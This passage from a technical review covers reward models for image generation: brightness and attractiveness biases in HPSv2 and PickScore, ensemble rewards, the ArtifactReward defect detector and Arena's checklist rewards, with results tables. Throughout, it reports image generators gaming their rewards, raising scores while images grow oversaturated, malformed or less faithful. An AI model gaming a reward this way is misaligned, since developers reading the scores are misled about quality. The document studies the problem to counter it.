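In the sample images, training on HPSv2 produced bright lighting, complex and detailed compositions, and vivid colors. Training on PickScore produced dimmer, simpler images with muted colors. The effect on quality depended on the generator. BrushNet's images were already vibrant, and HPSv2 made them too bright, cluttered and unnaturally colorful, whereas PickScore toned them down. FLUX.1 Fill's images were plainer, so they benefited from the brightness, detail and color that HPSv2 added.

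GPT-4's ratings fit this account. Training with PickScore raised BrushNet's BrushBench score by 3.3 points and FLUX.1 Fill's by only 0.3, while training with HPSv2 raised them by 0.5 and 0.8. In these short runs, even the mismatched reward model improved scores slightly. The decline came with longer training on HPSv2. A bias toward brightness can improve a generator whose images are too dull, but it makes them worse once they are bright enough.

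For the extension, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score the three attributes on BrushBench:

| Generator | Pairs chosen by | Brightness | Composition | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
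| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

A second judge, the open model Qwen3-VL, gave the same order in all six comparisons. For BrushNet, the ensemble's GPT-4 scores lie 74 to 82 percent of the way from PickScore's to HPSv2's, although the paper describes the ensemble as falling "squarely between the two". PickScore has only one of the nine votes, so it can't offset HPSv2 if most of the other members also lean toward bright and vivid images. For FLUX.1 Fill, the ensemble is near the middle, but the whole range is at most 1.2 points.

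The extension traces these preferences to the training data. GPT-4 scored 1,000 pairs of images from HPSv2's dataset and 1,000 from Pick-a-Pic, on which PickScore was trained. In HPSv2's data, the images people chose scored higher than the ones they rejected by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for color. In Pick-a-Pic, the differences were 0.01, 0.2 and −0.2.

This explains HPSv2's preference well and PickScore's less well. The Pick-a-Pic figures suggest that PickScore has almost no preference about brightness rather than a preference for dim images. If PickScore is neutral, averaging it with HPSv2 would dilute HPSv2's bias without canceling it. The attribute table isn't enough to tell which is true because it has no scores for the untrained generators.

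The reward scores conflict somewhat, at least for BrushNet. Training it on PickScore's pairs lowered its HPSv2 score on BrushBench from 27.51 to 27.32, while training on random pairs left it almost unchanged at 27.50. For FLUX.1 Fill, however, training on PickScore's pairs raised the HPSv2 score slightly, from 27.48 to 27.53. Whether two reward models conflict therefore depends partly on the images they score.

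Other work also finds that the two scorers differ. *Position* (2025) argues that training image generators toward one standard of beauty narrows artistic expression. One of its tests uses prompts that ask for "anti-aesthetic" images and checks whether a scorer prefers the image that a language model judged to fit the prompt. PickScore did so 85.1 percent of the time and HPSv2.1 56.5 percent. This fits PickScore's greater tolerance for dim or muted pictures, although PickScore may just be better at judging whether images match such prompts.

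### A preference that both scorers share

HPSv2.1 and PickScore both tend to give higher scores to more attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used an image-editing model to vary 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 portraits, which gave 16,000 images. They then measured the correlation between the strength of each edit and the scores. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness had the highest correlation for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, and CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor, used as controls, showed no comparable pattern.

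The preference probably comes from the raters. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image fidelity or quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

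Averaging PickScore with HPSv2.1 might therefore reduce a bias toward brightness but barely change a bias toward attractive faces. The nine-member ensemble would weaken the attractiveness bias somewhat, since not all its members share it. The correlations don't isolate attractiveness perfectly, because editing one attribute can change others, such as apparent age.

### The ensemble's scores from its own members

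On the six public scorers that Shen and colleagues kept as evaluators, the ensemble ranked first or second in 11 of 12 comparisons for BrushNet and seven of 12 for FLUX.1 Fill. They take this as evidence that the ensemble is "accurate and robust". But all six scorers belong to the ensemble and helped choose the training pairs, so a model trained on those pairs should score well on all six even if the scorers share a bias.

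The same pattern appears when a system searches for high-scoring images without training. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) used eight scorers to guide an image generator, first one at a time and then together by average rank. Guiding with a single scorer gave the best result on that scorer's own metric. The ensemble typically came second on each metric and had the best average rank, as expected from a method that optimizes a compromise among them. This balance is useful if all eight metrics matter, but it doesn't show that the images are better in ways the metrics don't measure.

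Circularity doesn't fully explain the inpainting scores. On BrushBench, the ensemble-trained BrushNet received a higher ImageReward score (13.04) than the model trained on ImageReward's choices (12.89). It also outscored the models trained on HPSv3's and UnifiedReward's choices on those two measures. Averaging seems to have removed errors specific to each scorer and kept what the scorers have in common, which could be quality, a shared bias or both (see the section on what averaging removes).

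A cleaner test would build the ensemble from eight scorers and evaluate the results with the ninth. The extension comes close once, when Shen and colleagues drop VQAScore because its choices had been the least useful. With VQAScore removed, the ensemble-trained FLUX.1 Fill's VQAScore on BrushBench rose from 9.152 to 9.186, while BrushNet's fell from 9.093 to 9.082. GPT-4's ratings rose by 1.4 points for FLUX.1 Fill and 0.6 for BrushNet. Adding another reward model doesn't always help, even when its errors differ from the others'.

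### Human comparisons and the check on GPT-4

For the user study, Shen and colleagues invited 30 volunteers to judge pairs of images blind. Each comparison of two models used 100 randomly chosen pairs, and the volunteers could pick either image or call a tie.

| Comparison | Ensemble-trained model preferred | Tie | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet against its untrained version | 40% | 43% | 17% |
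| FLUX.1 Fill against its untrained version | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| FLUX.1 Fill against HD-Painter | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| FLUX.1 Fill against PrefPaint | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The first two rows are good evidence that training on the ensemble's choices improved the images. Even if each pair received only one vote, leads of 23 and 30 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The last two rows are weaker evidence about the reward because they compare whole systems. For example, GPT-4 already rated the untrained FLUX.1 Fill above PrefPaint's generator, 83.9 to 80.3 on BrushBench.

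Neither paper reports a human comparison between models trained with the ensemble and those trained with the best single reward model (PickScore for BrushNet, HPSv2 for FLUX.1 Fill). The claim that the ensemble is nearly as good as the best single reward model, or better in longer runs, depends on GPT-4's evaluations.

To check GPT-4's choices, Shen and colleagues asked volunteers to pick the better image in 500 random pairs. GPT-4 agreed with them 86 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for HPSv2, 80 percent each for PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, and 77 percent for ImageReward. With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three to four percentage points, so GPT-4's lead over HPSv2 is uncertain.

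The pairs may also have been fairly easy. HPSv2 agreed with people only about 58 percent of the time, and PickScore about 60 percent, on the test set that Ma and colleagues built for HPSv3. And high agreement on random pairs doesn't show that GPT-4 is right about the unusual images that a generator produces after long training on HPSv2. Human ratings of those images would test the evidence for shared bias directly.

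The extension adds further checks on GPT-4's ratings. Shen and colleagues changed the weights of its three criteria in four ways, and the ensemble-trained models scored higher than the untrained ones each time. On BrushBench, Qwen3-VL also rated the trained models higher, by 2.3 points for BrushNet and 1.7 for FLUX.1 Fill. However, the two judges' ratings differ on what improved in BrushNet. In GPT-4's ratings, aesthetics account for 3.2 of the 3.7 points gained and structure for only 0.03, while the smaller gain in Qwen3-VL's ratings is spread fairly evenly over aesthetics, structure and the match to the prompt. These checks again compare the ensemble with untrained models, not with single reward models.

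### Weighted and calibrated versions of the ensemble

The extension also tests whether some reward models should get more weight than others. In one version, each reward model's weight is GPT-4's rating of the generator trained on that reward model's choices. GPT-4 also judged the results, so this evaluation is circular too. Its ratings on BrushBench rose from 83.1 to 83.5 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 89.2 for FLUX.1 Fill.

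The weights probably didn't cause the larger gain. GPT-4's BrushBench ratings for the nine versions of FLUX.1 Fill differ by only 1 percent, so the weights are almost equal and can change the choice of pair only when candidates are nearly tied. The 1.6-point increase may instead come from variation between training runs. A softmax version, which can concentrate the weight on a few scorers, gained less. Shen and colleagues warn that such weighting may make reward hacking worse.

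Their second change builds on CaPO, a method from *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025). CaPO puts different reward models on a common scale by converting scores into expected win rates. With N candidates, candidate i receives

(1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

from each reward model, and CaPO averages the results over the models. All the values lie between 0 and 1, but a scorer whose values barely vary still has little influence. If two images differ by 0.01, for example, the sigmoid gives only 0.502.

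The new version, CaEN, counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, whatever the margin. Without ties, a candidate's win rate is then (N − rank)/(N − 1), so averaging win rates gives the same order as averaging ranks. The main change is in the training loss, which, like CaPO's, penalizes the squared difference between how far the model separates the two images and the gap in their average win rates. If the preferred image has an average win rate of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the target separation is 0.6, and the loss rises again if the model overshoots it. DPO's loss keeps falling as the separation grows.

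| GPT-4 rating on BrushBench | Original ensemble | CaPO | CaEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | 83.1 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 87.6 | 88.5 | 88.5 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the original ensemble still suffers from reward hacking, because it beats CaPO on the public reward models but GPT-4 rates it lower. For FLUX.1 Fill, the original ensemble scores higher than CaPO on eight of the nine reward models. For BrushNet, it scores higher on only five, and the 0.6-point difference in GPT-4's ratings is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.9 they report for the original ensemble.

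They also found that CaEN amplified the biases that the reward models share. To offset this, they gave CLIPScore and Perception Encoder more weight. Limiting how far the model separates two images can slow reward hacking, but it doesn't change which image the reward models score higher.

Object removal, where the generator has to fill the gap with plausible background, provides some evidence that doesn't depend on learned judges of quality. Shen and colleagues trained BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill on the ensemble's choices for this task and compared 600 results with reference images. The average LPIPS, a measure of visual difference from the reference, fell from 0.082 to 0.071 for BrushNet and from 0.051 to 0.047 for FLUX.1 Fill. However, the test doesn't include training on a single reward model for comparison.

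## Image defects that existing reward models fail to penalize

HPSv2 and PickScore are biased toward different colors and brightness levels, so combining them can offset some of the bias. But the combination can't discourage malformed hands if neither model penalizes them. Hong and colleagues looked for such defects by training one image generator on several very different rewards and checking which defects appeared under all of them.

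### Four rewards and eight scores

The generator was Janus-Pro, an open model that produces an image token by token, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues trained it on four rewards:

- HPSv2, which the paper calls HPS;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects in the prompt;
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
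- HPSv2 and the detector together.

During about 3,000 steps of training, Hong and colleagues tracked HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor, PickScore, DeQA (which predicts image quality), the detector, ORM, VQAScore and UnifiedReward.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor | Detector, ORM | Vivid colors, dramatic lighting, rich backgrounds |
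| Detector | Detector | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the objects |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. The HPSv2 training curves stop at step 1,200 because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

Training on HPSv2 and the detector together gave steadier, more moderate gains, so each reward limited some of the other's damage. But the training still favored HPSv2, and the images stayed oversaturated.

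The size of these effects is uncertain because each published curve covers only one category of prompts, and a score that falls in one category may stay the same in another. On their poster, Hong and colleagues label the HPSv2 curve as coming from object prompts, the detector curve from position prompts and the ORM curve from color prompts.

### The same defects under every reward

The sample images show similar structural defects whichever reward the generator was trained on. Tennis rackets have impossible shapes, people have duplicated limbs, objects have overlapping outlines, and one human body has a bear's head. Hong and colleagues interpret these defects as the generator exploiting a loophole common to all the rewards.

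Their own measurements suggest that the defects were mostly there before training. One of their benchmarks is from *EVALALIGN* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned a vision-language judge on human answers to questions about bodies, hands, faces, objects and common sense. The judge gave the smaller Janus-Pro a faithfulness score of 0.76 before training and between 0.76 and 0.78 after training on any of the four rewards. If the judge is accurate, training added few defects and removed few.

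Whether such defects count as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) applies the term only if people judge the images to be worse. If a generator drew malformed hands before training and still draws them afterwards, the hands have not become worse, so they don't meet this definition. The rising reward is still misleading, because a developer may take it as a sign that the hands have improved.

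### Scoring clean and defective images

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test the reward models directly. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had labeled one clean and the other defective. A reward model received 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the defective image higher.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Defective image higher | Tie |
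|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward (new) | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Detector | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPSv2 | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| MANIQA | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |

With 202 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse than guessing by more than that margin, so they tended to favor the defective image.

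The detector's 0.58 has a different cause. It gave both images the same score in 71 percent of the pairs, because it still counts a bent racket as a racket. When its scores differed, it was right 78 percent of the time, almost as often as ArtifactReward. ORM and UnifiedReward behaved similarly.

These ties help explain why adding the detector to HPSv2 didn't remove the defects. When the detector scores two images equally, the HPSv2 score alone determines which gets the higher total. If HPSv2 is right as often on tied pairs as on the rest, and the detector's score determines the ranking of every other pair, the combination would favor the clean image only about 61 percent of the time.

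In one published example, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", any weighted sum of the HPSv2, detector and ORM scores with positive weights would be higher for the defective image than for the clean one. HPSv2 gave the defective image 0.29 and the clean one 0.23, the detector gave both 0.9, and ORM gave the defective image 1.0 and the clean one 0.6.

The test is limited because the two images in a pair can also differ in color, composition and detail, so HPSv2 may penalize a defect slightly but give more weight to another difference. *Diagnose-to-Generate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in any reward that gives a whole image a single score, since attractive lighting can outweigh an extra finger. Editing only the defect in each image would show whether HPSv2 penalizes it weakly or not at all.

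Comparing generators can hide a reward model's failure to penalize defects. Across 24 generators, Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.42 between HPSv2 scores and human ratings of faithfulness, and 0.13 for a CLIP score. HPSv2 can therefore help rank generators but be of little use for choosing between two images from the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training.

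### Shared preference and shared insensitivity

A shared preference for some feature and a shared insensitivity to a defect affect training differently. By the earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength λ, the odds of a defective image d against a clean image c from the same prompt become

π(d)/π(c) = π₀(d)/π₀(c) × exp((r(d) − r(c))/λ),

where π₀ is the starting policy. A shared preference for the defect makes the exponential greater than 1. If every reward model instead scores the two images equally, the exponential is exactly 1 and the odds stay where they were. Nothing in the reward favors the defect, but nothing removes it either.

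Defects can still become more common if they tend to occur with something the reward scores highly. Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of plain and busy images, and 10 percent of the plain ones and 40 percent of the busy ones have a defect. Overall, 25 percent of its images are defective. If a reward for rich detail raises the share of busy images to 90 percent, 37 percent of all images will be defective, even though the reward never scored a defective image above an equally busy clean one.

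Averaging reward models does not correct a shared insensitivity to a defect, just as it does not correct a shared preference. If a defect lowers quality by one point without changing any model's score, every model's error rises by one point, so the average's error does too.

A new reward can correct a shared preference only if it penalizes the feature by more than the existing rewards favor it. If the existing rewards are merely insensitive to the feature, however, even a small penalty shifts the odds toward clean images. The results from the 202 pairs suggest that both problems occur, since the detector and ORM produced many ties, while the aesthetic predictor and MANIQA mildly favored defective images.

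### Building a reward from about 200 images

ArtifactReward is a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen question. Hong and colleagues did not change the model's weights. They used about 200 generated images, labeled as clean or defective, to search for the wording that best separated the two groups. This method, automatic prompt optimization, works as follows:

1. The search starts with a simple question: "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?"
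2. It collects the labeled images that the model gets wrong with this question.
3. A language model considers samples of these errors, suggests what is wrong with the question and writes new versions.
4. The search scores all the old and new versions on the labeled images, keeps the best few and repeats the process.

The score for one image is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where p is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", and y is 1 for a defective image and 0 for a clean one. A confident wrong answer therefore costs much more than an uncertain one. The final question asks about irregular lighting, object placement, blending errors and other anomalies, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

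During training, the reward is the relative probability of "no":

R = 1/(1 + exp(log p_yes − log p_no)) = p_no/(p_yes + p_no).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

Hong and colleagues don't report the original question's accuracy, so it's unclear how much of the 0.80 accuracy comes from the search. They also don't say whether the images used in the search were separate from the 202 test pairs. If the two sets overlapped, 0.80 is probably too high.

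Rewording the prompt may not be enough. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Qwen model on five collections of images with human anatomy defects. When asked directly, the model found 0.9 percent of the defective images. On one collection, optimizing the wording alone raised its F1 score from 0.07 to 0.10, while adding labeled example images to the prompt instead raised it to 0.45. F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of reported defects that were real.

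These results don't contradict the 0.80, because ArtifactReward only needs to rank images. A model that answers "no" to every image can still assign that answer a lower probability when a hand has six fingers. But the results suggest that example images might improve ArtifactReward more than further changes to the question.

### More realism and less aesthetic appeal

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards and to the mix used by T2I-R1. They evaluated the results on *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require some knowledge of the world. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" calls for mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table gives the average ratings for the smaller Janus-Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1, without and with ArtifactReward.

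| Other rewards | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| HPSv2 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| Detector | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| T2I-R1 mix | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.52 |

Realism rose in every case, but aesthetic quality fell wherever HPSv2 was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated color. Another possible explanation is that adding a reward reduces HPSv2's influence, but this can't account for all of the gain in realism, because realism also rose by 0.15 when the detector was the only other reward.

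On the larger model, adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 and the detector raised realism from 0.57 to 0.65 but lowered aesthetic quality from 0.68 to 0.59. Training the same model on HPSv2 alone, an existing reward, had lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47.

### How independent are the judges?

GPT-4o and Qwen come from different developers, and GPT-4o played no part in the reward. But the benchmark measures nearly the same thing as ArtifactReward. For the top realism rating, an image must obey physical laws and have "No visual cues betraying AI generation". A higher rating shows that the training carried over to another model's realism ratings, but realism is also what the new reward targets.

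GPT-4o is also bad at detecting the defects that motivated the work. When Burgess and colleagues asked it directly about human anatomy, it found only 13.5 percent of the defective images. Rating realism is a different task, so GPT-4o may do better there. Still, some of the gain may come from more natural color and lighting, which the optimized question also covers, rather than from fewer extra limbs.

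Niu and colleagues compared the benchmark with human judgments, using five annotators per image on 180 images from each of two other generators. They also replaced GPT-4o with a Gemini or Qwen judge, which barely changed the ranking of 13 generators. Neither check covers generators trained to satisfy a defect detector, and such generators may produce unusual images that mislead the judges.

A second benchmark gives a less favorable result. *LMM4LMM* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge on ratings of 50,400 images, each rated by 16 people. The judge uses InternVL, a different vision-language model from the one behind ArtifactReward. Its perception score covers detail, vivid color, distortion and authenticity. Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 and the detector changed this score from 0.448 to 0.449 on the smaller Janus-Pro and from 0.462 to 0.456 on the larger one. Most other combinations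 gained a little more. Because the score covers both vivid color and freedom from distortion, a loss in one may have hidden a gain in the other.

The faithfulness judge from Tan and colleagues gives the most direct evidence about defects because it was trained on human answers about hands and bodies. Before this training, its average rating for hands was 3.99, compared with 1.03 from people; afterwards it was 0.95. For the smaller Janus-Pro trained on HPSv2 and the detector, adding ArtifactReward raised the score from 0.78 to 0.88. The score also rose with all the other rewards. The figures for the larger model are less reliable because Hong and colleagues report identical values, to four decimal places, for the detector alone and for HPSv2 with the detector, both with and without ArtifactReward.

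People labeled the 202 diagnostic pairs, but Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of images from the trained generators. The evidence that ArtifactReward reduces defects therefore consists of sample images and scores from learned judges.

*Diagnose-to-Generate* includes the missing comparison for a related method. Li and colleagues trained a detector, ARGUS, on their collection of 600,000 images with labeled defects. ARGUS draws a box around each defect, and they trained the image generator, FLUX, with a penalty applied mainly near the box. The images in a group share the early generation steps, which set the layout, and differ only in the later ones, so that the same region can be compared across the group.

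Training raised the model's ARGUS fidelity score from 62 to 86, but this is weak evidence of better images because ARGUS also supplied the reward. A separate detector found no anomaly in 74.8 percent of the trained model's images, up from 42.2 percent, and the trained model received 82.5 percent of preferences in a double-blind human study. These two results are good evidence that penalizing defects can improve images, although ARGUS used far more labeled data than ArtifactReward.

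### Known and unknown defects

Defect detectors also miss some defects. ArtifactReward scored the defective image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and training a policy on it does not discourage defects like those. As training removes the defects that ArtifactReward catches, the ones it misses will make up a growing share of the rest.

Detectors also transfer unevenly to new kinds of images. One detector that Burgess and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 0.87 on the collection it was designed for, 0.81 on another and only 0.61 on a third. Their own system, which adds examples and optimized questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.82 on human anatomy, 0.68 on animals, 0.53 on implausible interactions between objects and 0.40 on misshapen objects. The last group includes bent tennis rackets, so success with hands is little evidence that a detector will catch them.

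The way a detector represents an image can also hide a defect. *PhyMotion* (2026), which rewards realistic human movement in video, first converts each person into a 3D body model. This conversion may turn a distorted body into a plausible one before the reward is calculated. When each of 50 distorted clips was compared with each of 50 clean ones, the distorted clip received the lower reward in about 91 percent of pairs. The problem was therefore not severe, but the conversion can still hide some visible defects.

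A generator can avoid a penalty by hiding what it draws badly instead of learning to draw it well. ArtifactReward doesn't take the prompt as input, so an image with hands in pockets can score as well as one with correctly drawn hands. Janus-Pro's consistency ratings didn't fall, so it's unlikely that the model leaves out difficult parts wholesale, but hiding hands wouldn't lower those ratings when the prompt doesn't mention them. Li and colleagues test for this with 800 prompts that require the difficult subject or body part to be visible, and they count an image that hides it as a failure.

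Using a detector as a veto, as in the next section, stops high scores elsewhere from compensating for a defect, but only if the detector catches it. For a new kind of defect, ArtifactReward's main advantage is how little new labeling it needs. Once someone has looked at the generator's outputs and recognized what is wrong, a developer can label another couple of hundred images and repeat the search.

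## Arena's preference and checklist rewards, judged by public votes

The evidence for ArtifactReward came mostly from learned judges, and a high preference score could still outweigh ArtifactReward when the rewards were summed. Two 2026 papers from the company Arena and the University of California, Los Angeles, improve on both points. The researchers combine a preference reward with checklists drawn from the prompt, use detectors of known exploits as vetoes, and have people vote on the results.

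Arena runs a website where a user enters a prompt, sees images from two unnamed generators and votes for one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings for a public leaderboard. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a generator rated d points above another is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons.

### A checklist drawn from the prompt

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores an image by how many of the prompt's requirements it meets. Before training, Google's Gemini 3 Pro turns each prompt into yes/no questions about what the image should show and marks which questions depend on the answers to others. The table gives the questions for the prompt "A red cat sitting on a blue chair", with answers for an invented image of a blue chair with a red cushion and no cat.

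| Question | Depends on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cat? | None | No |
| 2. Is the cat red? | 1 | Counts as no |
| 3. Is there a chair? | None | Yes |
| 4. Is the chair blue? | 3 | Yes |
| 5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? | 1 and 3 | Counts as no |

During training, a vision-language judge, Qwen3.5-27B, answers the questions. The reward is the share of yes answers, which is 0.4 here. If the answer to one question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no. Without this rule, a judge might answer yes to question 2 because of the red cushion, which would raise the score to 0.6.

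The 10,000 training prompts come from Arena's users and have about 18 questions each. In a test on 1,810 such questions about 100 images, the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, gave the same answer as a person 91.9 percent of the time. Always answering yes would have matched the person 70 percent of the time. An alternative judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, caught only about half of the failures, so a policy trained with it would often receive credit for things it had left out.

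This checklist uses no preference data. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead learns one set of general questions from 256 pairs of images that people had compared, and weights each question by how well it helps predict their choices. The resulting reward is easier to interpret than a single score, but if people tend to choose the prettier image over the more faithful one, the learned weights will tend to favor the prettier image too.

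### Training on one reward or two

Ban and colleagues first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on one reward at a time with GRPO. After 1,000 steps on HPSv3, the HPSv3 score had risen 33 percent and the checklist score had fallen about 14 percent. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score 8 percent but did not raise HPSv3 or PickScore.

The 33 percent means little by itself, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. The checklist score has one, so its decline is easier to interpret. Kao and colleagues show what such a decline can look like. Given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, a generator trained on HPSv3 added an unrequested person, yet the image still received a high HPSv3 score.

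On FLUX.1-dev, the version of FLUX used in the earlier cases, training on PickScore alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1 percent. Training on the checklist alone raised it by 6.8 percent but lowered PickScore by 2.5 percent. Training on both, with each reward normalized separately, raised the checklist score by 10.5 percent and PickScore by 3.5 percent.

Surprisingly, the joint run gained more on the checklist than the run trained only on it, perhaps because cleaner, better-composed images make objects easier for the judge to recognize. If so, part of the gain comes from clearer images, not from following the prompt more closely. Both measures were also training rewards, so a rise in both doesn't yet show that the images are better.

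### More preference models or a different kind of reward

For a more independent comparison, Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose between pairs of images for 1,000 new prompts, judging each pair in both orders. They compared the joint policy with policies trained on single preference models and with one trained on a weighted sum of four such models (PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward 2.0). This directly tests adding more scorers of one kind against adding a scorer of a different kind.

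The table also gives checklist scores on the paper's benchmark, also named Arena-T2I Hard, which has 310 long and complicated prompts.

| Trained on | Wins against the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Benchmark, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Benchmark, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| HPSv3 | 32.9% | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| ImageReward | 32.8% | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| PickScore | 52.2% | 0.353 | 0.463 |
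| Four preference models | 38.2% | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| PickScore and checklist | 60.9% | 0.405 | 0.529 |

With Gemini as the judge, the four-model ensemble made Stable Diffusion 3.5's images worse, while PickScore with the checklist improved them. On FLUX.1-dev, the ensemble was about level with the original, with a 51.0 percent win rate, and PickScore alone reached 60.8 percent. HPSv3 slightly raised FLUX.1-dev's benchmark score, so whether it harms prompt-following depends on the generator.

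Gemini's verdicts may be biased toward the checklist policy because a model from the same family generated the checklists. Ban and colleagues therefore collected 1,899 votes on the Stable Diffusion images from people who could not see Gemini's verdicts. The next table shows how often the policy trained on both PickScore and the checklist won.

| Opponent | Human votes | Wins with people | Wins with Gemini |
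|---|---|---|---|
| Four preference models | 242 | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| ImageReward | 223 | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| HPSv3 | 189 | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| PickScore | 274 | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| Original model | 760 | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The win over the ensemble is far too large to be due to chance. The lead over PickScore alone is much less certain. Its 95 percent interval is roughly 50 to 62 percent if every vote was independent, and wider if not. People were much more tolerant than Gemini of the HPSv3 policy, which had become less faithful to its prompts.

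Ban and colleagues conclude that the ensemble amplified an aesthetic bias that all four preference models share. That is plausible, but two of the four did badly on their own, and adding them to PickScore could have hurt even if the models' errors were unrelated. A run that added the checklist to the full ensemble would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

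The trainers also combined the two policies' rewards differently, using separate normalization only for the checklist policy. This difference probably matters less, since a policy trained on a raw sum of PickScore and the checklist lost to the normalized version by only 48.7 to 51.3 percent.

The design of the checklist had a somewhat larger effect. Against the full method, a version that ignored the dependencies won 45.8 percent of comparisons, and one that used the same 15 general questions for every prompt won about 47 percent. A version that replaced PickScore with a second checklist about aesthetics won about 48 percent and took roughly ten times as much computation.

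The paper also splits these results into aesthetics and faithfulness, but the split is unreliable. The aesthetics figures come from the judge's overall score and nearly match the overall win rates (59.7 and 59.8 percent against PickScore, for example). The faithfulness figures come from a keyword search of the judge's written reasoning, which failed on 30 to 40 percent of the judgments.

### A rising reward and a falling win rate

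In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to stronger generators and a much larger preference model. They trained the Arena reward model on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. During training, they slightly varied the images' brightness, contrast and saturation so that the model would depend less on such features, but variations of 5 percent can't remove a preference for much brighter images.

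When they trained FLUX.2-dev, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs, on this reward alone, the reward kept rising while quality leveled off and then fell. The same happened with PickScore. They measured quality by how often Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the trained model's image over the original model's on 1,000 prompts from Arena users.

With the Arena reward model, the best checkpoint won only 50.7 percent of comparisons. Its win rate on faithfulness was below 50 percent and kept falling, while its win rate on aesthetics stayed at or above 50 percent. With PickScore, the overall win rate was below 50 percent from the first checkpoint on. Results were worse for Ideogram-4, another open generator. After training on the Arena reward model and a reward for correct lettering, its best checkpoint won 26.6 percent of comparisons with the original.

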